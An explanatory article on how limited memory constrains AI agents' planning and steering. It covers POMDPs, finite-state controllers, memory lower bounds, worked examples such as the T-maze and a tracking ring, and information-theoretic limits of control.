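# How limited memory constrains an AI agent's planning and control

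## What an agent's memory is and what it does

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes an environment, updates its memory and acts on the environment. Agents range from thermostats to delivery robots and language models that edit files and run programs for a user. All of them have finite memory, so they can distinguish only finitely many histories. Eventually, two different histories leave the same contents in memory, and the agent then behaves the same way after both as long as its later observations are the same. This is often harmless, but it does harm when the two histories require different actions.

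### Observing, remembering, acting

Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence 3e, Lecture 2.1*, divide an agent into a body, which senses and moves, and a controller, which receives observations from the body and sends commands back. The *Agents and Environments* section of their textbook describes the controller as two functions that run at every step. Both take the current memory and the newest observation as inputs. The function *remember* returns the memory for the next step, and the function *command* returns an action. The memory passed from one step to the next is the agent's memory state.

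An agent's history is the full sequence of its observations and actions. The textbook's example is a program that buys toilet paper for a household. Each day it observes the price and the stock and decides how many rolls to order. One reasonable rule is to order four dozen rolls whenever the stock is below five dozen and the price is below 90% of its average over the last 20 days. The rule depends on the history, but the program has access only to today's observation and whatever it stored earlier. To follow the rule exactly, it has to store each recent price. A program that uses less memory stores a single number, a running estimate of the average, and shifts it a little toward each new price. That estimate gives recent prices more weight and does not quite equal the 20-day average, so this program may sometimes order on a different day.

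### Acting on partial observations

An environment is partially observable when the current observation does not reveal its full state. For example, a camera facing a closed door does not show the room behind it. The standard model for acting in such an environment is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). *Solving POMDPs by Searching the Space of Finite Policies* (Meuleau, Kim and colleagues, 2013) defines a POMDP by finite sets of states, observations and actions, the probability of each observation in each state, the probability of each next state after each action, and the reward for each transition. The agent aims to maximize the expected sum of discounted rewards, $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

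A policy is a rule for choosing actions. If the agent could see the full state, a policy could be optimal while always taking the same action in the same state, so memory would add nothing. When part of the state is hidden, the best action can depend on the whole history.

Much of a history is usually irrelevant, though, and the belief state leaves the irrelevant part out. A belief state is the set of probabilities of the environment's possible states, given the history. Suppose that a door is either open or shut for good, with equal odds, and that a robot's sensor reads it correctly 80% of the time. After one reading of "open" the probability that the door is open is 0.8. After two it is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. One "open" and one "shut" bring it back to 0.5 in whichever order they come, so those two histories share a belief state. In general, after action $a_{t-1}$ and observation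 $y_t$, the new probability of state $s$ is

$$b_t(s) \;\propto\; O(y_t \mid s)\,\sum_{s'} P(s \mid s', a_{t-1})\, b_{t-1}(s').$$

The sum predicts where the environment has moved since the last step, and the factor $O(y_t \mid s)$ gives more weight to the states that make the new observation likely. An agent that acts on its belief state can do as well as one that keeps the entire history. The difficulty, as Kutay, Eryilmaz and Shroff (2026), in *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs*, point out, is that beliefs range over a continuum, so a finite memory generally cannot hold them exactly. (*Agents and Environments* uses "belief state" for anything an agent stores. In work on POMDPs the term has the narrower meaning given here.)

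An agent with finite memory can use a finite-state controller, a policy that chooses its action and its next memory state from the current observation and one of finitely many memory states. Kutay and colleagues measure the controller's size in bits, where $B$ bits allow at most $2^B$ memory states and the current observation does not count toward the total. Meuleau and colleagues represent the controller as a graph, with an action at each node and an arrow to a next node for each possible observation. In their graph, storing the latest observation takes up nodes. A reactive policy, which uses only the latest observation, therefore needs as many nodes as there are observations, but it needs only one memory state, or zero bits, in the scheme of Kutay and colleagues. The sizes in the two papers are therefore not directly comparable.

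### A corridor with a signal at the entrance

In the simplest problem that requires memory, a signal at one end of a corridor shows the agent which way to turn at the other. Bakker, in *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory*, used a T-shaped maze like this to test a learning agent, and *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (2022) formalizes it as a POMDP. A treasure lies at the upper or lower end of the T's crossbar with equal probability. In the first cell, the agent observes Up or Down, matching the treasure's location. It then observes Corridor in every cell until the far end, where it observes Junction. These later observations don't depend on where the treasure is.

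An agent without memory can still walk to the junction, because "move right when you see Corridor" needs no memory. There it has to turn. Say that it turns up with probability $p$. It is right with probability $\tfrac12 p + \tfrac12(1-p) = \tfrac12$ for every value of $p$, so neither a fixed habit nor a coin toss helps. One bit is enough to make it right every time:

| Observation | Memory state | Action | Next memory state |
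|---|---|---|---|
| Up | either | move right | U |
| Down | either | move right | D |
| Corridor | U or D | move right | unchanged |
| Junction | U | turn up | U |
| Junction | D | turn down | D |

*When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) reports that, in its version of the maze, the best policy that sees only the current observation has an expected return of 0.5, compared with 1.0 for the best policy with memory.

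In *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) distinguish what an agent needs for its current action from what it must remember for later. In the corridor, the agent doesn't need the bit to choose an action until it reaches the junction, but it must remember it at every step before then. They used an exact solver to check the conditions behind this result for corridors of up to 80 cells. With $R$ equally likely signals instead of two, the agent must remember $\log_2 R$ bits.

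An agent can also free memory once it no longer needs the information. In another of their tasks, a robot arm sees two binary cues, one for the side from which to grasp an object and one for the slot in which to place it, and then waits. It needs two bits of memory until the grasp, one bit until the placement, and none afterwards. If the slot cue were shown again just before the placement, the arm would not have to remember it at all.

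How long an agent must remember something is separate from how much it must store. Ni and colleagues measure memory by how many recent steps a policy has to look back over. By that measure, a 1,500-step corridor requires a memory 1,500 steps long, even though the agent only has to store one bit. A policy that reads only a window of recent observations needs a window as long as the corridor, whereas a finite-state controller can carry the signal over any distance. Meuleau and colleagues note that finite controllers can remember events from arbitrarily far back, but only a limited number of them.

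Kutay and colleagues prove that the choice between a window and an updated summary matters even when both use the same number of bits. In their example, an agent must guess a hidden label at every step. The label is 0 or 1, and 1 is initially less likely. At each step the agent receives a noisy reading of the label and the number of readings since the label was last redrawn. Only the number of 1s among those readings matters, not their order. In the three-bit case there are never more than seven readings per label, so eight memory states can hold the count, and a controller that keeps it is optimal. A controller that instead stores the previous three readings is not optimal, because even with the current reading it cannot distinguish 0000001 from 1110001. Both end in 0001, but the best guess is 0 after the first and 1 after the second, which has four 1s out of seven.

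These proofs establish what a memory of a given size could do. Whether a trained agent learns to do it is an empirical question, and some agents trained on the corridor did not. Ni and colleagues trained agents built on an LSTM, a network that rewrites a fixed set of numbers at each step. The agents had 128 such numbers, more than enough to store one bit, yet they began to fail at 250 steps and did worse than the best memoryless policy. Agents built on a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, solved corridors of 1,500 steps with a window that covered the whole episode. Li and colleagues trained small-memory agents by plain imitation, and the agents retained the signal in 8 of 8 runs at 10 cells, 3 of 8 at 40 and 5 of 8 at 80. The task required only one bit throughout, so these failures came from training, not a lack of storage.

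### Planning and steering

Planning is working out a sequence of actions, while steering is acting in a way that changes how probable the environment's outcomes are. Someone who plots a route across a city and then stays at home has planned without steering, whereas a thermostat steers the temperature of a room without planning. The one-bit agent in the corridor also steers, since it raises the probability of reaching the treasure from one half to one, and it needs only the table above to do so.

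An agent has to store any plan it makes, and *Agents and Environments* counts the stored plan as ordinary memory, whether it is a list of actions still to carry out or a counter that marks the current place in a fixed list. Following such a list without observing the world works only while the world behaves as expected. *Acting with Reasoning* gives the example of a robot that estimates its position from its own movements alone. Its wheels slip, and the errors soon add up until the estimate is useless. A plan drawn on a map may still help the robot, but the robot will need fresh observations along the way to reach its destination.

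### Where a language-model agent keeps information

A language-model agent runs the same loop on text. The model reads and writes tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. The agent can keep information in three places.

The model's weights are the numbers that training produced. They hold general knowledge, such as how to write a Python function. They usually stay fixed while the agent works, so they contain no record of what happened earlier in the task.

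The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can take into account when it produces the next one. The text inside it serves as working memory and includes the user's instructions, tool results and the model's own earlier output. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, a window of $n$ tokens can hold $V^n$ different texts, so its capacity is $n \log_2 V$ bits. For a vocabulary of 100,000 and a window of 200,000 tokens, that is about 3.3 million bits. How much of this capacity a model can use well, and what resources that takes, has to be measured.

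External memory is information outside the weights and the context window that the agent can read back. It can be a file, a database, or a trace left in the environment. Li and colleagues came across such a trace by accident in a task where a robot arm lifted an object to find which of four weight classes it belonged to, put it down, waited, and then had to act on the weight. Under load, the arm set the object down slightly forward and turned, by an amount that depended on the weight. A decoder could identify the class from the observations during the wait with 88.5% accuracy, against 25% by chance. The researchers discarded the recording and changed the set-up so that the object always returned to the same position.

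The harness is the software around the model that runs its tools and decides what enters its context. If a coding agent asks to run a test suite, the harness runs it and inserts the output, perhaps shortened, into the context. When the window is nearly full, the harness may replace earlier text with a summary, which is called compaction. The *remember* function of a language-model agent is therefore partly in the model and partly in the harness. Suppose a user opens a long session by forbidding any change to the production database. That prohibition is part of the task state, the facts about the present situation that determine what should be done next. If the summary omits it and no file records it, the agent must choose its next action without it, like the memoryless walker at the junction.

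### Three requirements

If two histories call for different actions, now or after the same later events, and no observation will distinguish them before the agent must act, the agent needs a different memory state for each. This sets a minimum number of memory states for good decisions.

An agent also has to gather enough information to act on. In the corridor, it receives the signal without having to look for it. In a second version by Ni and colleagues, the signal lies one step behind the starting point, so the agent must first walk away from the goal to read it. How much an agent should gather depends on how much it can retain. *More Than Irrational* (2025) describes simulated agents in a maze where the clue is an object in a side room. The agent with perfect memory looked once and went straight to the correct end. With a 40% chance of losing the memory, the agent learned to collect more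 observations of the object, and at 70% it learned to go back and check again. The agent with no memory skipped the room and guessed.

Finally, planning takes working space, meaning the storage a computation needs while it runs. In a sliding-tile puzzle, the agent can see the whole board, which is enough to determine the best move, so it needs no record of the past. But to find that move by search, it has to keep track of the positions it has reached and the alternatives it has yet to try. A memory limit caps how much an agent can hold at once, while a limit on time or computation caps how many steps it can take. *Computational Limits*, in *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, lists computation time and memory as separate resources.

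## How many memory states good decisions require

In the corridor, an agent with one memory state earns half of what an agent with two can earn, and a third state would add nothing. Kutay and colleagues turn this comparison into a general measure. Let $V^*$ be the highest expected discounted reward of any policy that may use the whole history, and let $V^*(B)$ be the highest that a finite-state controller with at most $2^B$ memory states can reach. The loss from having only $B$ bits is

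$$D(B) = V^* - V^*(B).$$

If $D(B)$ is zero, $B$ bits are enough for optimal decisions in that environment. If it is positive, better design or longer training cannot make up the difference without more memory. $D(B)$ is defined using the best controller of each size, however hard it is to find.

### Where a small memory must lose reward

To bound $D(B)$ from below, Kutay and colleagues look for time steps at which confusing two histories would lose a lot of reward. For a fixed time step $t$, they sort some of the belief states that could arise into $N$ classes so that, for any given current observation, each class has a different best action and every other action lowers the expected reward from then on by at least $\eta$. They leave out belief states in which two actions are almost equally good, since confusing these does little harm. They call such a sorting a "decision witness".

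A controller's total loss is the discounted sum of what it loses at each step, and the loss at a step is never negative. The loss at step $t$, multiplied by $\gamma^t$, is therefore a lower bound on the total. Let $E$ be the event that the agent's belief at step $t$ falls into one of the classes. When $E$ occurs, a wrong action costs at least $\eta$. To choose the right action, the agent has to work out the class $\Theta$ from its memory state and the current observation $Y$, because no two classes share a best action. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how often anyone can pick the right one of $N$ possibilities from incomplete information. For every controller $\kappa$ with $B$ bits, it gives

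$$V^* - V^\kappa \;\ge\; \gamma^t\,\eta\,P(E)\,\frac{H(\Theta \mid Y, E) - B - 1}{\log_2 N}$$

whenever the right-hand side is positive. $H(\Theta \mid Y, E)$ is the uncertainty about the class, in bits, that remains after the current observation. If the observation gives the class away, this term is zero and the agent needs no memory at that step. $B$ is the most that the memory can contribute. (The published bound is a little stronger. Instead of $B$, it subtracts the information about the class that the best $B$-bit summary of the history could carry, which is at most $B$.) The agent's actions can change how often $E$ occurs, so the bound on $D(B)$ uses the controller that makes the right-hand side smallest.

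Fano's inequality applies very generally, but it can be loose. Suppose there are 16 equally likely classes and the current observation reveals nothing about them. With two bits of memory, the fraction is $(4 - 2 - 1)/4$, so the agent must be wrong at least a quarter of the time. Simple counting gives a much higher bound of three quarters, because four memory states can lead to at most four different answers. With three bits, the bound from Fano's inequality falls to zero, while counting still gives one half.

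One of the paper's own examples shows how loose the bound is. The agent has to name which of $K$ hidden sources is producing a stream of noisy bits, and the bound is positive only when $B$ is below $\log_2 K - 2$. With 1,024 sources, the bound proves that an agent with seven bits of memory loses reward, provided that the source stays active long enough for the readings to identify it, but it doesn't establish any loss for an agent with eight or nine bits.

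### Tracking a position on a ring

In another example from the same paper, the counting argument gives the loss exactly. An object moves around a ring of $K$ positions. It starts at a random position, which the agent observes, and at every later step it moves by a random displacement of up to $m$ positions in either direction. With probability $q$ the agent then observes the new position. Otherwise it observes only the displacement. The agent earns a reward of 1 whenever it names the exact position, and its answers don't affect the object.

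An agent with the full history adds each displacement to the last known position and is never wrong, so $V^* = 1/(1-\gamma)$. An agent with $B$ bits is also right whenever it observes the position. When it observes a displacement, its best answer depends only on its memory state, so it has at most $2^B$ answers to choose from. All $K$ positions are equally likely given the displacement, and the agent is therefore right with probability at most $2^B/K$. Each step after the first costs at least $(1-q)(1 - 2^B/K)$ on average, and the discount factors of those steps add up to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Hence, for $2^B$ no larger than $K$,

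$$D(B) \;\ge\; \frac{\gamma(1-q)}{1-\gamma}\left(1 - \frac{2^B}{K}\right).$$

When $2^B$ divides $K$, a controller exists that loses exactly this much, so the inequality becomes an equation. For $K = 16$, $q = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the best value is 10, and the losses are as follows:

| Bits | Memory states | Chance of being right after a displacement | Loss $D(B)$ | Best value with $B$ bits |
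|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/16 | 6.75 | 3.25 |
| 1 | 2 | 1/8 | 6.3 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 4 | 1/4 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 8 | 1/2 | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 16 | 1 | 0 | 10 |

The fourth bit recovers 3.6, more than the first three combined. An agent one bit short of what it needs can therefore do much worse than its nearly sufficient memory suggests. This depends on the reward, because a rough idea of the position would be worth more if near misses also earned something.

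The controller that reaches the bound with three bits stores the remainder when the object's position is divided by 8. When the object moves by +3, the controller adds 3 to the remainder and takes the remainder after division by 8 again. This always narrows the object's location to two opposite positions, and the controller is right half the time. If it instead stored which pair of neighbouring positions the object is in, this information would deteriorate as the object moved. An object at 4 or 5 that moves by +1 is now at 5 or 6, which belong to different pairs. A good memory state must be useful for the present decision, and the agent must also be able to update it from the next observation alone.

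Kutay and colleagues also consider the case where some readings are lost. The lower bound then counts only the displacement steps at which the full history still determines the object's position. In the long run, these make up about 46% of all steps if one reading in ten is lost, compared with 80% if none are. The bound falls because even an agent with unlimited memory is then often unsure where the object is.

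### Recent observations and updated summaries

The simplest way to use a limited memory is to keep the last $w$ observations, but this works badly on the ring. If the object moves by at most one position per step, an observation has 19 possible values (16 positions and three displacements), so four bits cannot store even one past observation in full. A window of ten past observations takes about 43 bits and still fails whenever neither the window nor the current observation contains a position. Once the first observation has dropped out of the window, this happens on $0.8^{11}$, or about 8.6%, of steps, whereas the four-bit controller that keeps a running position is never wrong.

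A single bit of memory can be more useful than a window of recent observations, however long. Suppose a lamp is initially off, and at each step someone either presses its switch or leaves it alone, with equal probability. The agent hears a click for each press and has to say whether the lamp is on. One bit, flipped at every click, always gives the right answer. A window of $w$ observations shows how many clicks occurred within it, but not whether the lamp was on when the window began. Both possibilities are equally likely, so the agent is right half the time, whether $w$ is 10 or 10,000. A language-model agent that keeps only the latest lines of a log runs a similar risk.

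Both failures go away if the window includes the agent's own last answer. That answer was correct, so it summarizes the history up to that point, and the agent can update it by adding the latest displacement or by reversing it after a click. Including past answers does not always help. In the noisy-label problem, where a window does worse than a running count, Kutay and colleagues prove that storing both past actions and past readings still falls short for every budget of three bits or more. An answer in that problem records only which label looked more likely, but the agent needs to know how many readings favoured it.

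### Choosing what the memory states represent

Kutay and colleagues use the same reasoning to design controllers. Their method, RECAP, requires a model of the environment, which it simulates to collect a large set of predicted beliefs. A predicted belief is the agent's probabilities for the next state just before the next observation arrives. RECAP selects up to $2^B$ of these beliefs as representatives, and the memory state is the index of one representative. When an observation arrives, the controller updates the stored representative by Bayes' rule and chooses an action with a planner that looks a fixed number of steps ahead. It then predicts the next belief and stores the index of the nearest representative. Because the controller stores a prediction, it uses no memory on the current observation, which the agent has anyway when it decides.

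RECAP selects the representatives by starting with a widely spread set and making swaps that lower a score. Half of the score's weight is on the reward lost when a representative leads to a different action than the original belief would have. The other half is on how far beliefs are from their representatives, both immediately and after another update. The method can therefore tolerate large errors in a belief if they don't change the action.

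On 11 standard test problems, with two to four bits, RECAP had the best average return or tied for it on nine and came second on the other two. The competing methods had the same memory budget and the same planner. These four problems show the range of results:

| Problem | Bits | RECAP | Best competing method | Window of observations | Planner with the full belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| shuttle | 3 | 32.94 | 28.23 | 0.00 | 32.94 |
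| 4x4 | 4 | 3.71 | 1.48 | 0.61 | 3.73 |
| 4x5x2 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 2.08 |
| network | 3 | 272.62 | 275.60 | −108.57 | 290.10 |

On shuttle, eight well-chosen memory states did as well as the full belief. On 4x5x2, a 16-state controller earned less than a third of the full-belief return, but this doesn't establish that $D(4)$ is large, because a better 16-state controller may exist. Proving that every such controller must lose that much would take a lower bound like the one for the ring. Kutay and colleagues leave for future work the question of how closely practical controllers approach the bound as $B$ grows.

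The paper also proves an upper bound on RECAP's own loss, but the bound does not cover these experiments. The proof requires that the discount factor times a sensitivity constant be below 1. The experiments mixed a uniform distribution, with 2% weight, into the stored belief before each Bayesian update, which makes the constant at least 98. The condition would hold only for discount factors below about 0.01, where almost nothing beyond the immediate reward counts. The evidence for RECAP is therefore the measured returns.

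### Environments that look alike

An agent may also have to work in several environments without being told which one it is in. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, prove that doing well in all of them can require the agent to distinguish them in its memory. The result applies when a state looks the same in two environments and, for some goal, every near-optimal policy reaches it with probability at least $\rho$, at step $t_1$ in the first environment and $t_2$ in the second. No action in that state is good in both environments, and in each environment a good action is worth at least $g$ more than any action that is not good.

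Suppose that one agent comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible value in both environments. In the first, it can choose a bad action at the shared state with probability at most $\varepsilon/(\rho\gamma^{t_1} g)$, since otherwise its total loss would exceed $\varepsilon$. The same holds in the second environment with $t_2$. The agent therefore nearly always takes an action from one set in the first environment and hardly ever does so in the second. Its actions depend only on the goal and its memory, so the contents of its memory must differ too. Let $M_1$ and $M_2$ be the probability distributions of the memory at the shared state in the two environments. Their total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to any event, satisfies

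$$\mathrm{TV}(M_1, M_2) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{\rho\,\gamma^{t_1} g} - \frac{\varepsilon}{\rho\,\gamma^{t_2} g}.$$

For example, let every near-optimal policy reach the state at step 10 in both environments, with $\gamma = 0.99$, $g = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The distance is then at least 0.78, and someone who could read the agent's memory could identify the environment at least 89% of the time if both were equally likely. The theorem holds for any kind of memory, including one that a neural network has learned and nobody has interpreted. It does not count memory states, but a simple extension does. If $N$ environments all require different actions at the same state, an agent that always acts correctly needs at least $N$ memory states there, or $\log_2 N$ bits. (A second theorem gives stronger conditions under which the memory also contains an approximate model of the environment's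 dynamics.)

Yamin and colleagues tried out the idea in a small gridworld. A corridor leads to a fork with one endpoint above it and one below. The agent sees its position and which endpoint it should reach. In one environment the "up" and "down" actions work as named, and in the other they are swapped. The corridor gives no clue, but one move at the fork reveals the answer, since the agent then sees which way it went. After training, the researchers fitted a simple classifier that tried to predict the environment from the agent's internal activity at the fork. They report averages over eight training runs:

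| Agent | Success rate | Classifier accuracy, first arrival at the fork | Classifier accuracy, later arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Window of three steps | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.97 |
| Recurrent, sees positions | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.97 |
| Recurrent, sees positions and its own actions | 0.78 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| No memory, told the environment | 1.00 | – | – |
| Recurrent, told the environment | 0.78 | – | – |

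Once the agent had made a revealing move, memory separated the two environments almost perfectly, and a short window was enough because the evidence was recent. Other factors also affected the success rates. The recurrent agent succeeded only 78% of the time even when it was told which environment it was in, so a lack of information cannot explain why the other recurrent agents fell short. The memoryless agent did worse than the 50% it would have achieved by always choosing the same action at the fork. Yamin and colleagues attribute this to contradictory training signals, which often left it stalling at the fork or going back into the corridor.

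The experiment also falls outside the theorem's conditions. On first arrival, an agent has no evidence about which environment it is in, so its memory has the same distribution in both. The theorem then implies that no agent can be close enough to optimal in both environments for the bound to apply. Optimal value is defined by an agent that already knows the environment, while a real agent has to risk a wrong first move. The results on later arrivals fit the theorem's main idea, but they do not test the bound.

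### How large the requirement can grow

An agent can need a very large number of memory states when there are many possible environments. *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (van der Vegt, Jansen and Junges, 2023) studies agents that face one of $N$ known environments without knowing which. The environments share the same states, which the agent can see, but differ in how actions change the state. A policy wins if it reaches a target with probability 1 in every environment. In a small example, the agent can ask two questions before guessing which of three environments it is in, and only the correct guess leads to the target. The agent has to remember which environments its experience has not yet ruled out.

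A memory that records which of $N$ environments are still possible needs at most $2^N$ states, and it is always enough to win if winning is possible. Some problems need far fewer states. For example, an agent trying $N$ possible passwords can go through them in a fixed order and needs only a counter. But van der Vegt and colleagues prove that in some problems every winning policy needs a number of memory states exponential in $N$.

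Even then, the agent needs only a modest number of bits. With 30 environments there are about a billion subsets, but the agent can store the current one in 30 bits, one for each environment. An exponential number of memory states makes it very hard to write the policy out as a table or search through all such tables, but storage isn't a problem for an agent that can update the 30 bits by a rule and compute its action from them.

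With discounted rewards, a finite number of memory states is always enough to come close to the optimum, because discounting makes late rewards small. If the reward at each step is at most 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the total discounted reward from the 45th step onward is less than 0.1. An agent that remembers the first 44 steps exactly can therefore come within 0.1 of the optimum. With two possible observations per step, this takes at most 44 bits of memory.

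That argument fails when the agent's goal is its long-run average reward, because the distant future then counts as much as the present. Chatterjee, Saona and Ziliotto (2019) nevertheless prove in *The Complexity of POMDPs with Long-run Average Objectives* that for every finite POMDP and every $\varepsilon > 0$, some finite-state controller comes within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal average. But for some goals that depend on which states are visited infinitely often, there are problems in which an agent with infinite memory succeeds with probability 1 and every agent with finite memory succeeds with probability 0.

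The theorem does not bound the controller's size. In the proof, the agent works in blocks of steps. Between blocks, it carries a summary of which states are now possible for each group of starting states, and there are finitely many such summaries. Within a block, it remembers everything that has happened since the block began. The blocks must be long enough for average rewards to settle near their limits, and the proof shows that a sufficient length exists but gives no upper bound on it.

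No computable formula can give a sufficient number of memory states for every POMDP and every $\varepsilon$. If one existed, an algorithm could approximate the optimal average reward for every POMDP by listing all deterministic controllers up to that size, calculating the average reward of each and taking the best. Chatterjee and colleagues cite an earlier proof that no algorithm can do this. A search through ever larger controllers will eventually find a good one, but in general nobody can tell when to stop.

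Two examples show what the memory states have to preserve. In the first, the agent receives no observations. The environment alternates between two states, each of which rewards a different action, and it starts in the second with probability 3/4. Both states are always possible, so an agent that remembers only which states are possible learns nothing and earns 1/2 on average. An agent that uses one bit to alternate its actions earns 3/4. In the second example, an initial signal shows which of two subsystems the agent is in, and the same long sequence of actions and signals can then occur in both. The optimal average is 5/6, but an agent that remembers any fixed number of its most recent actions and signals earns at most 1/2.

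### Finding a good controller

A small controller can be hard to find even when we know one exists. Evaluating a given controller is easy. Meuleau and colleagues show that the pair of memory state and environment state forms a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its present one. The controller's value can therefore be computed by solving a set of linear equations with one unknown for each pair. Finding the best deterministic controller of a given size, however, is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every problem. With four actions and ten observations, there are about a million deterministic controllers with one memory state and about $10^{18}$ with two.

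Extra memory can also make an optimal controller easier to find, even when it doesn't raise the optimum. Lusena, Li and colleagues (1999), in *My Brain is Full*, searched for controllers in ten small problems, running each search method 100 times. In one problem, McCallum's maze, the best controller has a value of 7.63 with one memory state and 11.27 with two, and further states don't increase it. Local search, which keeps making small improvements until none remains, found an optimal controller in 34% of runs with two memory states, 57% with three and 63% with four. Simulated annealing, a variant that sometimes accepts a change for the worse, found one in 72%, 87% and 90% of runs, respectively.

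Lusena and colleagues suggest a geometric explanation for why extra memory states help. A search restricted to two states can get stuck at a controller that no single change improves, and additional states can provide a way around it. Their own figures include exceptions, although they describe the benefit as consistent across all their problems and methods. A genetic algorithm, which recombines the better controllers in a population, found the optimum in McCallum's maze in 36% of runs with two states, 30% with three and 32% with four. Larger memories made every search slower because there were more controllers to consider.

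## How much information steering an environment takes

On the ring, the agent named the object's position but could not move it. An agent that steers can change what it observes, and its success depends partly on how much it knows about that thing when it acts. The entropy of a quantity $X$, $H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$, measures in bits how uncertain its value is. Entropy is zero when one value is certain and $\log_2 n$ when $n$ values are equally likely.

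### Requisite variety

W. Ross Ashby, an early theorist of cybernetics (the study of regulation in machines and living things), stated a limit that he called the law of requisite variety. Girolami, Schmidt and Adesso (2015), in *Towards Quantum Cybernetics*, explain it with the example of a driver. If a pedestrian steps into the road, the driver has to brake, and if it starts to rain, the driver has to switch on the wipers. A driver with only one response to everything will get at least one of these wrong. Ashby measured variety as the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable possibilities. For disturbances $D$, responses $R$ and outcomes $O$, the law is

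$$V_O \ge V_D - V_R.$$

With eight kinds of disturbance and two responses, there will be at least four kinds of outcome. The law assumes that different disturbances lead to different outcomes whenever the response is the same. Windscreen wipers break this assumption because they clear rain, snow and spray alike, so the driver doesn't need a separate response to each.

In terms of entropy, the law has a short proof:

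$$H(O) \;\ge\; H(O \mid R) \;=\; H(D \mid R) \;=\; H(D) - I(D;R).$$

The inequality holds because knowing the response cannot raise the average uncertainty about the outcome. The first equality is the assumption about outcomes. $I(D;R)$ is the mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the response reduces uncertainty about the disturbance. A large repertoire of responses is therefore not enough. For example, a driver who presses pedals at random varies their responses, but the mutual information is zero because the responses don't depend on the disturbance.

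### What one bit can achieve

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, extended this reasoning to actions that can reduce uncertainty by themselves. Let $X$ be the state of the system before the controller acts and $C$ the action it selects. If $\Delta H_{\text{closed}}$ is the reduction in the system's entropy when the controller uses what it has observed, and $\Delta H_{\text{open}}$ is the largest reduction that any fixed action achieves blindly, then

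$$\Delta H_{\text{closed}} \;\le\; \Delta H_{\text{open}} + I(X;C).$$

Each bit that the controller gathers about the system can lower the system's entropy by at most one bit more than acting blindly would.

Suppose a dial has eight positions, numbered 0 to 7 in a circle, and should point to 0. A disturbance turns it to one of the eight positions with equal probability, and an agent may then turn it by any number of positions. If the agent acts without observing the dial, all eight positions remain equally likely, so $\Delta H_{\text{open}}$ is zero. If the agent can tell whether the dial is in 0–3 or 4–7, it can leave the dial alone in the first case and turn it back by four in the second, so the dial always ends up between 0 and 3. If it can tell which of the pairs 0–1, 2–3, 4–5 and 6–7 the dial is in, it can always bring the dial to 0 or 1.

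| Groups the agent can distinguish | Information | Entropy left | Chance that the dial ends at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 3 bits | 1/8 |
| 2 | 1 bit | 2 bits | 1/4 |
| 4 | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1/2 |
| 8 | 3 bits | 0 bits | 1 |

If a reset button sent the dial to 0 from any position, $\Delta H_{\text{open}}$ would be three bits and the agent would need no information.

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, define the blind term in the bound as the largest entropy reduction a fixed action can achieve from any starting distribution, including ones that differ from the actual one. Suppose a ball is equally likely to be in any of four bins. One lever moves the contents of bins 1 and 2 into bin 1 and leaves the others alone. A second lever moves the contents of bins 3 and 4 into bin 1, those of bin 1 into bin 3, and those of bin 2 into bin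 4. Pulling either lever blindly lowers the entropy from 2 bits to 1.5. An agent that knows which half of the bins holds the ball can choose the lever that lowers the entropy to zero. One bit of information therefore removes 1.5 bits more than acting blindly from the same distribution. The theorem still holds because the blind term is one full bit, which a lever removes when the ball is equally likely to be in either of the two bins whose contents it combines.

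An agent can also receive information that doesn't improve its control. Suppose a switch should be off but is on 10% of the time, and a sensor misreports its position 10% of the time. The sensor supplies about 0.21 bits of information about the switch. But when it reads "on", the switch is equally likely to be on or off, so flipping it is no better than leaving it alone. When it reads "off", the agent should leave the switch alone. If the agent can only flip the switch or wait, it does no better with the sensor than it would by always waiting.

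Sometimes an agent's rule makes poor use of the information it has. Touchette and Lloyd analyse a controller that measures a deviation with random error and subtracts the whole measurement. If the deviation and the error are normally distributed with the same variance, this correction replaces the deviation with the error and leaves the variance unchanged, even though the measurement carried half a bit of information about the deviation. Subtracting half the measurement halves the variance, which lowers the entropy by half a bit, the most the bound allows.

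Cao and Feito (2012), in *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems*, show that when an agent acts repeatedly, the entropy reduction at each step depends on what it learns beyond what its earlier actions already reflect. Hearing a second time that the dial is between 4 and 7 doesn't help. Many systems, however, keep producing new uncertainty, so the agent needs a steady supply of information just to keep that uncertainty from growing.

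### Keeping an unstable system in bounds

The standard example is a system whose state is a single number that the agent wants to keep near zero:

$$x(t+1) = a\,x(t) + u(t) + z(t).$$

Here $u(t)$ is the agent's correction and $z(t)$ is noise. If $a$ is greater than 1, the system is unstable, and any deviation grows by the factor $a$ at each step. A small lean in a pole balanced on end grows in roughly this way.

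Suppose the agent knows only that $x$ lies in an interval of width $w$. One step later, the interval has width $aw$, plus whatever the noise adds. Applying $u$ shifts the interval but does not narrow it. If the agent receives one of $M$ possible messages at each step, the best it can do is divide the interval into $M$ equal parts and learn which part contains $x$. Apart from the noise, the width is then multiplied by $a/M$ at each step, so it stays bounded only if $M$ is greater than $a$, a result known as the data-rate theorem. The smallest sufficient number of messages is $\lfloor a \rfloor + 1$, where $\lfloor a \rfloor$ is $a$ rounded down, so an agent needs two messages for $a = 1.5$ but three for $a = 2$.

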